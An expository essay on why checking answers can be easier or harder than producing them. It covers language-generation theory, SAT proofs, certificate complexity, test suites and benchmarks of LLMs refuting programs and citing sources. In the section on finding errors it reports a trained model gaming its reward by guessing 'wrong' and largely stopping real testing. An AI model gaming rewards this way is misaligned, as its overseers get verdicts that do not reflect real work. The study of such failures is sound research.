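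A program that applies grammar rules at random produces grammatical but useless sentences. People usually have something particular to say, and Peyrichou points out that generating under such constraints can be NP-hard. Peyrichou therefore rejects the slogan that generating is easy and parsing is hard. The more basic difference is that a recognizer has to handle whatever string it is given, while a generator may be free to choose which string to produce. Someone writing a summary has only some of this freedom, because they can choose the words but not the source, the length or what the reader needs to know.

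### Learning what is valid

In all these cases the checker knows the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones, but language models have to learn it from examples. According to Davidson and colleagues, statistical theory suggests that checking has an advantage here too, because learning to separate two kinds of thing is generally easier than learning the full distribution of both. Other results show that whether checking is easier depends on the kind of examples and on what the generator has to achieve.

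Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game between an algorithm and an adversary. Both know an infinite list of languages, where a *language* is just an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each one appears eventually. The algorithm can ask whether a string belongs to any numbered language on the list, but nobody tells it which number is K. There are two goals it might have:

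- *Identification*: from some point on, always name K correctly.
- *Generation*: from some point on, always produce a string of K that the adversary has not yet revealed.

Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that identification is impossible for most lists, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list.

One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of strings. Every language on the list is a sequence of equally spaced numbers that continues for ever, either upwards or in both directions. If the adversary reveals 4 and 10, the step must divide 6, so 16, 22, 28 and so on must also belong to K, and the algorithm can keep generating them.

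But it can't identify K. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "every whole number from 0 upwards". If the algorithm never guesses this, the adversary continues forever and the algorithm is always wrong. If it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "every whole number from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. If the algorithm keeps making these guesses, the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, positive and negative, and the algorithm is wrong infinitely often.

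Other lists need a cleverer method. At step *t*, the algorithm takes the first *t* languages on the list and discards any that don't contain every string revealed so far. From the rest, it keeps each language that is contained in all the surviving languages before it. These form a chain, each inside the one before, and the algorithm produces a new string from the innermost. Eventually K joins the chain and stays there. From then on, the innermost language is either K or contained in K, so the new string is valid, although the algorithm never identifies K.

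Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) connect identifying a language to checking an answer in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their checker receives strings from K, can test whether a model would output a particular string, and must eventually settle on whether all the model's outputs are valid. They prove that this is possible for exactly those lists that allow identification.

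The whole-number example shows why. Suppose the model outputs every whole number, positive and negative. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the checker objects to the model, then reveals −1, waits for the next objection, reveals −2, and so on. No number of valid examples is enough to check this model, although two are enough to generate for ever. Checking becomes possible for every list if the adversary has to go through every string and label it valid or invalid, because the checker can then approve the model until one of its outputs is labelled invalid.

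### Errors in generating and errors in classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that generating valid text is harder than classifying text as valid or not, which looks like the opposite conclusion.

They turn a language model into a classifier by looking at the probability that it gives to each string. If there are |E| possible errors, the classifier accepts a string when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test is an equal mixture of valid training text and errors drawn at random. With |V| valid strings, they prove that

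generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The proof treats the model's errors above and below the threshold separately. Because the test is half valid text and half errors, twice the classification error is the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model produces those errors at least as often as their share of all errors. The share of the model's output below the threshold equals the share of training text below it, give or take δ. Valid strings make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the bound.

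A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test, at least 19.5%, less δ, of the answers it generates must be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

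Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would bring them closer to the training text. But a model can avoid errors if δ grows. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a mistake, but its output looks nothing like the training text.

The two theorems don't conflict, mainly because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may produce only a small, safe part of the language, such as 16, 22, 28, even if K contains every whole number, whereas Kalai and colleagues describe models whose output resembles the whole range of their training text. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show that if a generator must cover the whole language without making errors, the task becomes impossible for most lists. Labelled invalid examples make it possible again, as they do for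 checking.

The classifiers also differ. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, the classifier is the generator itself with a threshold added, and its score is an average over a mixture of valid text and errors. The theorem rules out a model that generates well and resembles its training text but classifies badly on that test. It doesn't imply that every good classifier can generate. Karbasi and colleagues' checker has a much harder task, because it must learn from valid strings alone and eventually stop making mistakes.

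Neither theorem limits the algorithms' running time, so neither bears on P versus NP. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) does limit it, and includes a case where checking is easier than generating. Assuming that a certain kind of digital signature is secure, there is a family of languages where a program can quickly learn from labelled examples to tell valid strings from invalid ones, but no polynomial-time program can learn from valid examples to generate the full range of valid strings. Signatures have a similar gap, since anyone with the public key can check one but only the holder of the private key can make one.

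### Making checking easier in advance

A task's place on Wei's spectrum can change because, as Wei points out, preparation can make checking much easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and good test cases can replace a tedious reading of someone's code. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. For the task of naming a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers, but a name that isn't on the list may still be right.

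Preparing an answer key usually means solving the problem, which is inefficient for checking one answer but very efficient when the same key can check ten thousand.

Keys also work best when there is only one right answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a graph in which the shortest route between two points has a certain length. The key would have to include every graph that qualifies, and the checker would have to decide whether the submitted graph is a relabelled version of any of them. Finding the shortest route in the submitted graph is much easier and needs no key.

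## Why one error is easier to certify than the absence of errors

A checker who can't confirm that an answer is right may still be able to show that it is wrong. No finite list of confirmed cases would prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, but a single even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would refute it. Anyone could confirm the exception by checking every pair of positive whole numbers that adds up to it.

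Such an exception is a *refuting witness*, compact evidence that a claim is false. A claim of the form "P(*x*) for all *x*" is false exactly when P(*x*) fails for some *x*. If P is easy to check for a single *x*, then any *x* for which it fails is a refuting witness.

To confirm the claim, the checker needs either an argument that covers every *x* at once or a check of every case. Sometimes the argument is short. For example, the product of two odd numbers is always odd because (2*a* + 1)(2*b* + 1) = 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1.

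### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

A logical formula is *satisfiable* if some setting of its true-or-false variables makes it true. Programs that test for this usually take the formula as a list of *clauses*, each of which gives some alternatives and requires at least one of them to hold. Here are four clauses about *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

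Without clause 4, the formula is satisfiable, and the certificate is "*x* and *y* are both true". Checking such a certificate takes one pass through the formula, even with thousands of variables.

With clause 4 the formula is unsatisfiable, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a proof in two steps. If *x* is false, clause 1 forces *y* to be true, which breaks clause 2, so *x* must be true. But then clause 3 forces *y* to be true, which breaks clause 4. Each step lists the clauses it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

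Proofs like this are easy to check line by line, but they can be extremely long. Nobody knows of a kind of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. If one exists, NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. Someone who has looked for a satisfying setting and failed therefore faces the question in the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* of how they know they have looked hard enough.

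A problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, shows how large the difference can be. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

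They turned the question into a formula with one variable for each number (true for red, false for blue) and two clauses for each triple, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colours, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825 there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings to rule out. Their program split the problem into a million parts, ran for about two days on 800 processor cores, and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the proof.

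Checking this proof still took a lot of computation. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), it took about four processor years, which is about as much work as 800 cores do in two days. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the exercise with a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. The search took 508 processor days and the checking took 2,608, plus another 871 to add the details that the checker needed. The proof was still worth having, because the search program is complicated and a mistake in it could easily go unnoticed.

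A later proof is about ten times larger. *Schur Number Five* (2017) shows that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be divided into five groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum, but that the numbers from 1 to 161 can't. (The two numbers may be the same, so 1 and 2 can't share a group.) The proof of impossibility is more than two petabytes even when compressed, and checking it took about 36 processor years.

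In a variant of this problem, the two numbers have to be different. A conjecture from the 1950s held that five groups could cover the numbers up to 196 and no further. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) refutes it with five lists that cover the numbers from 1 to 207. To check them, a program confirms that every number appears exactly once and looks at 10,609 pairs and their sums. The lists would fit on one page, but they don't show whether five groups can reach 208.

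Nobody has shown that the two impossibility results need such enormous proofs. Someone may yet find a short proof of either, as people have for many other "for all" claims.

### Certificate complexity

The difference between NP and coNP is of little use for a text that someone can read in full. Suppose we mark each of a document's *n* sentences with a 1 if it has a mistake and a 0 if it doesn't. The *OR* of these *n* bits is 1 if there is a mistake anywhere and 0 otherwise. A program can compute it in polynomial time by reading all the bits, so the problem is in P, and neither answer needs a certificate. But to convince a busy reader that there is a mistake, someone only has to show them one bit, while proving that there are none means showing them all *n*.

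*Certificate complexity* measures this difference by counting how much of the input someone has to reveal. Buhrman and de Wolf (2000) define it in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, a survey. Let *f* be a yes-or-no question about an input *x* of *n* bits. A set S of positions, with the values that *x* has there, is a certificate if

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* that agrees with *x* on S.

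A certificate for *f* on an input *x* is a set of bits of *x* that, once revealed, determines the value of *f* whatever the hidden bits are. The certificate complexity of *f* on *x* is the size of the smallest such set, and the certificate complexity of *f* is the largest of these sizes over all inputs. It is often computed separately for "yes" and "no" inputs because the separate values are useful. For OR on *n* bits, it is 1 for "yes" inputs, since a single revealed 1 determines the answer, and *n* for "no" inputs, since any hidden bit could be a 1.

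A certificate in this sense has to be part of the input, whereas a certificate for a problem in NP can be any string. The measure also gives an exact number for each *n*, so it applies to a single 300-page document and not just to an infinite family of documents.

Part of the input is sometimes enough to prove a "no" answer. For example, the input might list which of the 4,950 pairs among 100 towns are joined by a road, and the question might be whether you can drive from every town to every other. Showing 99 roads that connect all the towns proves a "yes". You can prove a "no" by dividing the towns into two groups and showing that no road joins the groups, which reveals at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs.

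A reader who has to find a certificate unaided may need to read far more than the certificate. In *Decision Trees*, a draft textbook chapter, Arora and Barak (2006) imagine an adversary who makes up the bits as the reader asks for them. For OR, the adversary answers 0 every time until one bit is left. The reader still doesn't know the answer, so in the worst case they have to read all *n* bits, even if the last one is a 1 that would have settled the question on its own.

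The gap between these two numbers is limited. If every input has a certificate of at most *k* bits, a reader who knows *f* can always find the answer by reading at most *k*² bits. Every "yes" certificate must disagree with every "no" certificate at some position, because otherwise one input could contain both. In each round, the reader picks a "no" certificate that fits everything read so far and reads the input at its remaining positions. If they all match, the answer is "no". If not, the reader has read at least one new bit of every "yes" certificate that was still possible. After at most *k* rounds, those certificates have no unread bits left, and the reader knows the answer.

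A hotel with ten floors of ten rooms shows that the limit can be reached. Suppose a guest wants to know whether every floor has a free room. Opening ten doors is enough to prove either "yes" (a free room on each floor) or "no" (a floor that is completely full). A guest who isn't told which doors to open may need to open all 100.

Arora and Barak describe the match between certificate complexity and NP and coNP as only a rough analogy. In certificate complexity, when both answers have short certificates, a reader can find the answer by reading fairly little of the input. Nobody knows a similar rule for running time. For example, the question of whether a number has a factor below some limit has short certificates for both answers, because the full list of prime factors settles it and a Pratt certificate can prove that each factor is prime. Yet there is no publicly known fast way for an ordinary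 computer to answer it.

Certificate complexity counts the bits that must be read but leaves out the work of confirming that those bits settle the answer, which can be much harder. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) points out that when *f* has a short description, such as a logical formula, confirming that a proposed certificate is valid is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in coNP. Even offering an empty certificate amounts to claiming that the formula has the same value whatever its variables are, and confirming that may take a proof like the one for 7,825. This problem does not come up with OR, because a single 1 is obviously enough.

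### What a test proves

A *unit test* runs a piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with what the tester expects. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one in the list. The function correctly returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 2, but for the list −5, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2.

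The second test refutes the claim that the function always works only if the expected output is right and the input is one the function should handle. A tester who thinks that the largest of 3, 7 and 2 is 3 will make a correct function fail the test. If users only ever need positive numbers, a failure on the list −5, −2 doesn't refute the claim. When two programs give different outputs for the same valid input, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

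These conditions matter in practice. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that over a quarter of the tests in CodeContests, a collection of tests for programming-contest problems, broke the problems' own rules about inputs. Removing such tests from a newer collection lowered the share of wrong programs it caught from 82.2% to 82.1%. A few wrong programs had been failing only on inputs they never had to handle.

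A passing test shows only that the program works on that input. In the row of bits, each legal input is one position, with a 1 if the program fails there, so a passing test reveals one 0. Testing can prove a function correct if it has only 256 possible inputs, since a computer can try them all. But a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them at a billion a second would take more than 500 years. To rule out errors in such a function, someone has to reason about the code instead, for example by writing a formal proof of correctness.

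Wrong programs often pass the tests that researchers use to grade language models. Shi and colleagues found that four widely used test collections caught only 75% to 86% of the wrong programs on 2,000 contest problems. Their system, CodeHacker, writes tests aimed at a particular program's weaknesses and raised the share caught to about 96%.

Every model graded scored lower with the stronger tests. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about one in 50 of its programs that had passed was wrong. Qwen3-32B without step-by-step reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, or about one in 15. GPT-5-Mini moved from slightly behind Gemini 3.0 Flash to slightly ahead.

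Human programmers make such mistakes too. On some contest websites, users can attack one another's accepted programs by submitting an input that makes them fail. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 of these inputs, for 5,578 problems. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models attack 5,060 programs that had passed every test on a Chinese site, the Universal Online Judge, including tests added after earlier attacks. With repeated attempts, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B made more than 10% of them fail. The researchers chose more programs from problems where earlier attacks had succeeded, so the share for the whole site is probably lower. These figures are for contest problems, which state exactly what a correct program must do. Ordinary software rarely has such a clear standard, so its remaining errors are harder to count.

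### Finding the error

The length of a witness, the work of confirming it and the work of finding it can be very different. The same is true of proofs that something is impossible.

| Claim | Evidence | Work to confirm | Work to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row of a million bits contains a 1 | One position | One look | Up to a million looks |
| 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite | Two factors | One multiplication | "Three years of Sundays" for Frank Cole |
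| The function for the largest number is wrong | A list of two numbers | One run | A minute's thought |
| No colouring works for 1 to 7,825 | Almost 200 terabytes | About 4 processor years | About 4 processor years |

We can know that a witness exists without having one. Some programs compare long texts by computing a short fingerprint of each. There are more texts than fingerprints, so two different texts must share one, and the program will treat them as identical. Finding such a pair by trying texts at random may take too long to be practical. A separate component of CodeHacker constructs these pairs using the mathematics of common fingerprinting methods, and it broke every program of this kind that it attacked.

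The best way to search also depends on the error. Some contestants deliberately add code that gives a wrong answer only when one unlikely number appears in the input. Random testing would almost never find the number, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

For subtle errors, finding the witness is usually the hard part. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures this with REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs that people submitted to Codeforces programming contests. The model receives the problem and the wrong program, and has to write code that prints a legal input on which the program fails. A computer then runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the outputs, so confirming a witness takes almost no effort.

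OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found a witness for at most 8.9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct program raised its success rate only to 9.3%. Two programs can work in completely different ways, so having both doesn't reveal where their outputs differ. A computer can search for a difference by running both on many inputs. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote a random search that could use the correct program in this way, it found witnesses for 15.1% of the programs, up from 4.0% when it had to write its own slow but simple solution to compare against.

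Sinha and colleagues chose programs whose errors were hard to find, so 8.9% is not the success rate for ordinary bugs. They left out the easiest problems and gave priority to programs that had passed many tests. From the resulting 403 programs, they dropped 58 that failed on random inputs from a model that hadn't seen the code, and 21 with deliberately planted errors. If they had kept the 58 and o3-mini had broken all of them, its success rate would have been about 23%, still less than half of 48%.

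The 48% is also uncertain, because it comes from a formula that converts ratings into chances of success, and nobody ran the model on these problems to confirm it. The model may also have seen some solutions to old contest problems in training, since they are public, whereas Codeforces doesn't publish most of the inputs that break wrong programs. Xu and colleagues found evidence for this explanation on their own benchmark, where models did worse at solving newer problems but were about equally good at breaking programs for new and old ones.

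Later models are far better at finding witnesses. Xu and colleagues' harder set has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before another user broke them. On the most similar programs in REFUTE, the two best models had succeeded only about 4% of the time. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro broke 44% of the harder set in one attempt and 61% of an easier set, but solved only 39% of the benchmark's problems. All eight models tested broke a larger share of the harder set than the share of problems they solved, the reverse of the result on REFUTE. The two tasks draw on different mixes of problems, so the comparison is loose, but it makes it hard to conclude from REFUTE that language models are generally worse at refuting programs than at writing them.

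*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same two sets. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% of the easier set and 67% of the harder one in a single attempt without running code, and the best model tested broke 79% and 77%.

Every program in these sets and in REFUTE is wrong, so a model that always answered "wrong" would never misjudge one. Deng and colleagues therefore built another benchmark in which a third of the programs are correct. On its harder half, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 88% of the wrong programs, but only 82% of its verdicts were right, so it must also have rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs. Requiring a witness prevents such mistakes, since a correct program has no legal input on which it fails, but failing to find a witness doesn't show that a program is correct.

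The same imbalance affected the model that Deng and colleagues trained for this task. At first they rewarded it only for giving the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could do well by guessing "wrong", and it almost stopped running tests. They then withheld most of the reward for rejecting a program unless the model supplied an input that made the program fail. They could not demand similar evidence when it accepted a program, so it could still earn the full reward by guessing "correct".

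More attempts find more errors, but they also cost more. Gemini 3 Pro eventually broke 93 of 100 programs from the harder set. Xu and colleagues estimate that 20,000 attempts by the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B cost about a dollar per program. The Universal Online Judge receives roughly 100,000 programs a year, so attacking them all this way would cost about $100,000, while running its ordinary tests costs less than $500. Even 20,000 failed attacks don't show that a program is correct, because some of the programs that survived repeated attacks fail only on very specific inputs, and others make random choices, which makes it hard even for experts to construct an input that breaks them.

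## Certifying a faithful summary and exposing an unfaithful one

A single error is enough to make a summary wrong, just as it is for a program. Anyone can run a program on a failing input and see it fail, but a false sentence in a summary looks like any other until someone compares it with the source.

That comparison can be put as a formula. Let C be the claims in the summary and P the passages in the source. The summary is faithful if

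for every *c* in C there is a *p* in P such that *p* supports *c*, and no *q* in P overrides *p*.

A passage *p* supports a claim *c* if a reader of *p* can see that *c* is true according to the source. A passage *q* overrides *p* if it corrects, withdraws or reverses the relevant part of *p*, as an erratum does. A passage can be one sentence or, for claims that need more, several sentences from different pages.

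"There is a *p*" is easy to check if the summary's writer points to the passage, because the checker then only has to read it and make one judgment. "For every *c*" requires that judgment for each claim, perhaps 20 times for a one-page summary. "No *q*" is the hard part, because any passage the checker hasn't read could be the erratum. In terms of certificate complexity, one passage is enough to show that a claim is supported, but showing that no other passage overrides it can take the whole source.

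Researchers often leave out the laborious part of checking a claim, which is searching the other documents for anything that conflicts with it. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduces a small fact-checking model and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have checked against documents. It counts a claim as supported if and only if at least one document supports it, so a claim passes even if another document retracts what the supporting document said.

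One bad claim is enough to show that a summary is unfaithful, but how much work this takes depends on what is wrong with the claim. If the source contradicts the claim, then the claim and the passage that contradicts it are usually a sufficient refuting witness, and a short one. The exception is when the source corrects that passage elsewhere. If the cost is £3 million on page 10 but corrected to £2 million on page 200, a summary that gives £2 million is right even though it contradicts page 10. Such corrections are rare in most documents.

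An unsupported claim has no such witness. A critic can quickly point to the claim, but confirming that no passage supports it requires going through the source.

### A summary with three errors

Suppose that the full report on the footbridge has 300 paragraphs, and that a summary makes 20 claims about it. Seventeen are fine and three are not:

| Claim in the summary | What the report contains | What exposes the claim |
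|---|---|---|
| The bridge cost £3 million. | Paragraph 12: "The bridge cost £2 million." | Paragraph 12 |
| A third of its users were cyclists. | Nothing about cyclists | All 300 paragraphs |
| It can safely carry 400 people. | Paragraph 40: "The April tests showed that the bridge can safely carry 400 people." Paragraph 260: "The gauge in the April tests was faulty. The true limit is 250." | Paragraph 260 |

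The writer has attached a quotation to every claim except the one about cyclists. For the claim about cost, the writer quoted paragraph 12 correctly but then misreported it.

A checker who compares each claim with its quotation makes 19 comparisons. They will notice that £3 million doesn't match £2 million, and that the claim about cyclists has no quotation. But they will approve the claim about 400 people, because it matches paragraph 40 exactly.

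To catch this last error, the checker has to look for paragraphs that override a claim. Each of the 18 claims that match their quotations could be overridden by any of 299 other paragraphs, which makes 18 × 299 = 5,382 comparisons. In practice the checker would read the report once with all 18 claims in mind, or search it for words like "tests" and "limit". Searching is quicker but misses any correction that uses different words.

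If paragraph 260 had shown only that the gauge was faulty, exposing the claim would take even more work. The checker could dismiss paragraph 40 as evidence, but would still have to rule out a second test with the same result described in another paragraph.

The checker can search all 300 paragraphs for support for the claim about the cyclists, or can refuse the claim until the writer supplies a passage. Refusing takes the checker no work, but it will also reject some claims that the source does support. Accepting only programs without loops involves the same trade-off. A missing quotation doesn't prove that the writer made the claim up, but the checker may not need that proof.

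A checker who only wants to know whether the summary is faithful can stop at the incorrect £3 million figure. If the writer corrects only that figure and sends the summary back, it will still be unfaithful, and the remaining errors will take more work to expose.

### What a quotation proves

A computer can instantly check whether a quotation appears in a source, without trusting whoever supplied it. A quotation that passes is therefore a certificate that the source contains those words, but only a partial certificate for the claim next to it, because a genuine quotation can accompany a false claim.

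GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was an early system that relied on quotations. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to answer questions with a quotation from a web page. After a short round of training, it copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. They fixed the rest by restricting the model to strings that occur in the page whenever it was quoting.

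Human raters judged that even the best versions of GopherCite gave a plausible answer supported by the quotation for only 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite skipped the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80% for the remaining questions.

Raters accepted some wrong answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true. Part of that gap is due to false sources, which an answer can still summarize faithfully. But the Red Bull page accurately reported a slogan, which the answer presented as fact.

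A quotation can also mislead by stopping too early. In a broadcast discussion from LLM-AggreFact, one speaker expects airlines to claim that weather and labour problems are out of their control. Another replies that he believes they are in the airlines' control, then says of the weather, "I understand", and objects only to the excuse about labour. The summary reports that experts disagree with the airlines about both. Quoting only the first sentence of the reply would support the summary, but the next few words contradict it. Menick and colleagues describe a version of this problem across several documents, where an answer quotes one study and the reader cannot tell that others failed to replicate it.

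Some claims have no short quotation that supports them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupation to support. A summary that says "the report never discusses the cost" has the same problem. Certifying such a claim is as hard as showing that an ordinary claim is unsupported.

GopherCite could give only one quotation per answer, so it couldn't support claims that combine several passages. Later systems can give more, but checking the combination is still hard. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool that adds scientific evidence and other patients' experiences to health posts. Of 621 quotations, 77.3% matched their sources directly, and another 19.5% were close enough to count as paraphrases on an automatic similarity score. Such a score can be high for two sentences that differ only by a "not". The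 evaluation also counted a claim as supported if its quotations matched their sources, without testing whether the claim followed from the quotations. When a claim combined several sources, no single quotation could confirm it. A validator found these claims medically accurate, but a claim can be accurate without following from the sources it cites.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has people and a model give separate ratings for whether each exact passage that a model cites supports the claim and whether it is relevant. A paragraph about how the town tested its bridge is relevant to the claim that the bridge is safe, even if the bridge failed the tests.

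The most detailed measurements come from medicine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four sets of medical guidelines and attach a quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation was in the section it came from, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim. Finally, for claims with only partial support, a model searched the sections that the answering model had read for the missing evidence. Here are the results for six of the models, as percentages of each model's claims:

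| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the claims that fell short included a detail missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the 12 weeks. Less often, a model overstated a recommendation's strength or applied it to too many patients. Longer claims did worse, but both of the larger Claude models tested scored below GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length. Explicitly asking for quotations that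 covered every point helped most models but did not close the gap.

The search found the missing evidence for most of these claims, so the fault was usually in the quotation, not the claim. A checker who rejected every claim whose quotation didn't fully support it would have discarded 63% of what Claude Opus 5 wrote, although the guidelines supported most of it.

Only two of the roughly 7,000 claims with genuine quotations contradicted them. This is not very reassuring, because a model that picks its own evidence is unlikely to pick a passage that contradicts its claim. The judge was given only the question, the claim and the quotations when deciding whether the quotations were sufficient, so it would have approved the claim that the footbridge can carry 400 people.

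### Whether people agree about support

The formula treats "*p* supports *c*" as a test with a definite answer, and the estimates of effort above assume that the test is quick once someone has found the passage. One way to check whether the answer is definite is to measure how often people reach the same verdict on the same comparison. Researchers usually report agreement on a scale such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

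The agreement on the clinical quotations is encouraging. Two annotators independently judged 70 claims against their quotations and reached a kappa of 0.853. Both helped run the study, so they probably understood the categories unusually well.

Annotators agree much less on hard cases, even when the source is short. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 660 summaries that ten language models wrote of 66 passages, choosing summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Half the passages were between 106 and 380 words long. Most of the 11 annotators were experts, and they had very little searching to do, because their software highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to whatever part of the summary they selected.

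When annotators worked alone in the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, alpha was 0.679 for whether a summary contained an unwanted error, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. Much of the difficulty came from additions that the passage doesn't support but that are common knowledge or reasonable inferences. Bao and colleagues gave these a separate label, "benign". The formula doesn't determine how to treat them, because it doesn't specify how much background knowledge a reader may bring to *p*.

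Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, estimated how common such cases are. They took 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and had four language models judge them. If a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and three automatic checks found its reasoning sound, people took another look. That left 344 claims, with these results:

- In 117, the benchmark's label was wrong.
- In 68, the model was wrong.
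- In 159, the answer was debatable.

Two annotators reviewed each of these claims alongside a model's reasoning. They took about four minutes per claim and at first agreed on only 52.4%. The debatable claims make up 9.1% of the collection, and there may be more among the claims that nobody re-examined.

Some debatable cases depended on background knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Others depended on precision, as when the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. The largest group, 38%, came from documents that gave incomplete or indirect information.

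Seo and colleagues had already dropped about 42% of the original examples because a model classified their claims as impossible to judge on their own. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which can't be checked without knowing what "this" refers to. So even splitting a summary into the set C takes some judgment.

Even when judges disagree about a summary, there may be a right answer. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined summaries from two older news benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval, where the original label and the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all match. The news articles in these benchmarks average less than 400 words. Two adjudicators independently reached the same verdict on 87.8% of 41 disputed summaries from QAGS-C and 83% of 100 from SummEval. Where both models disagreed with the label, the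 final verdict favoured the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. The adjudicators could see the models' explanations, which may have helped them find real errors but may also have swayed them both in the same direction.

### Whether people apply the whole formula

Most benchmarks give each summary one label, and researchers take "faithful" to mean that every sentence has support. To test whether people label summaries this way, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. The researchers then combined the verdicts into a strict score, which is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise, and an average score, which is the share of sentences that pass.

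On two of the benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. On HaluEval, for example, the correlation for the largest model was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the strict score. People seem to accept some summaries because most of their sentences are right.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm turns a strict score from 1 to 0 but barely changes the average. To check for this, Zhang, Feng and Zhou had a person label 492 sentences. According to a proof in the paper, false alarms could account for the result only if the models' error rates were higher than they were.

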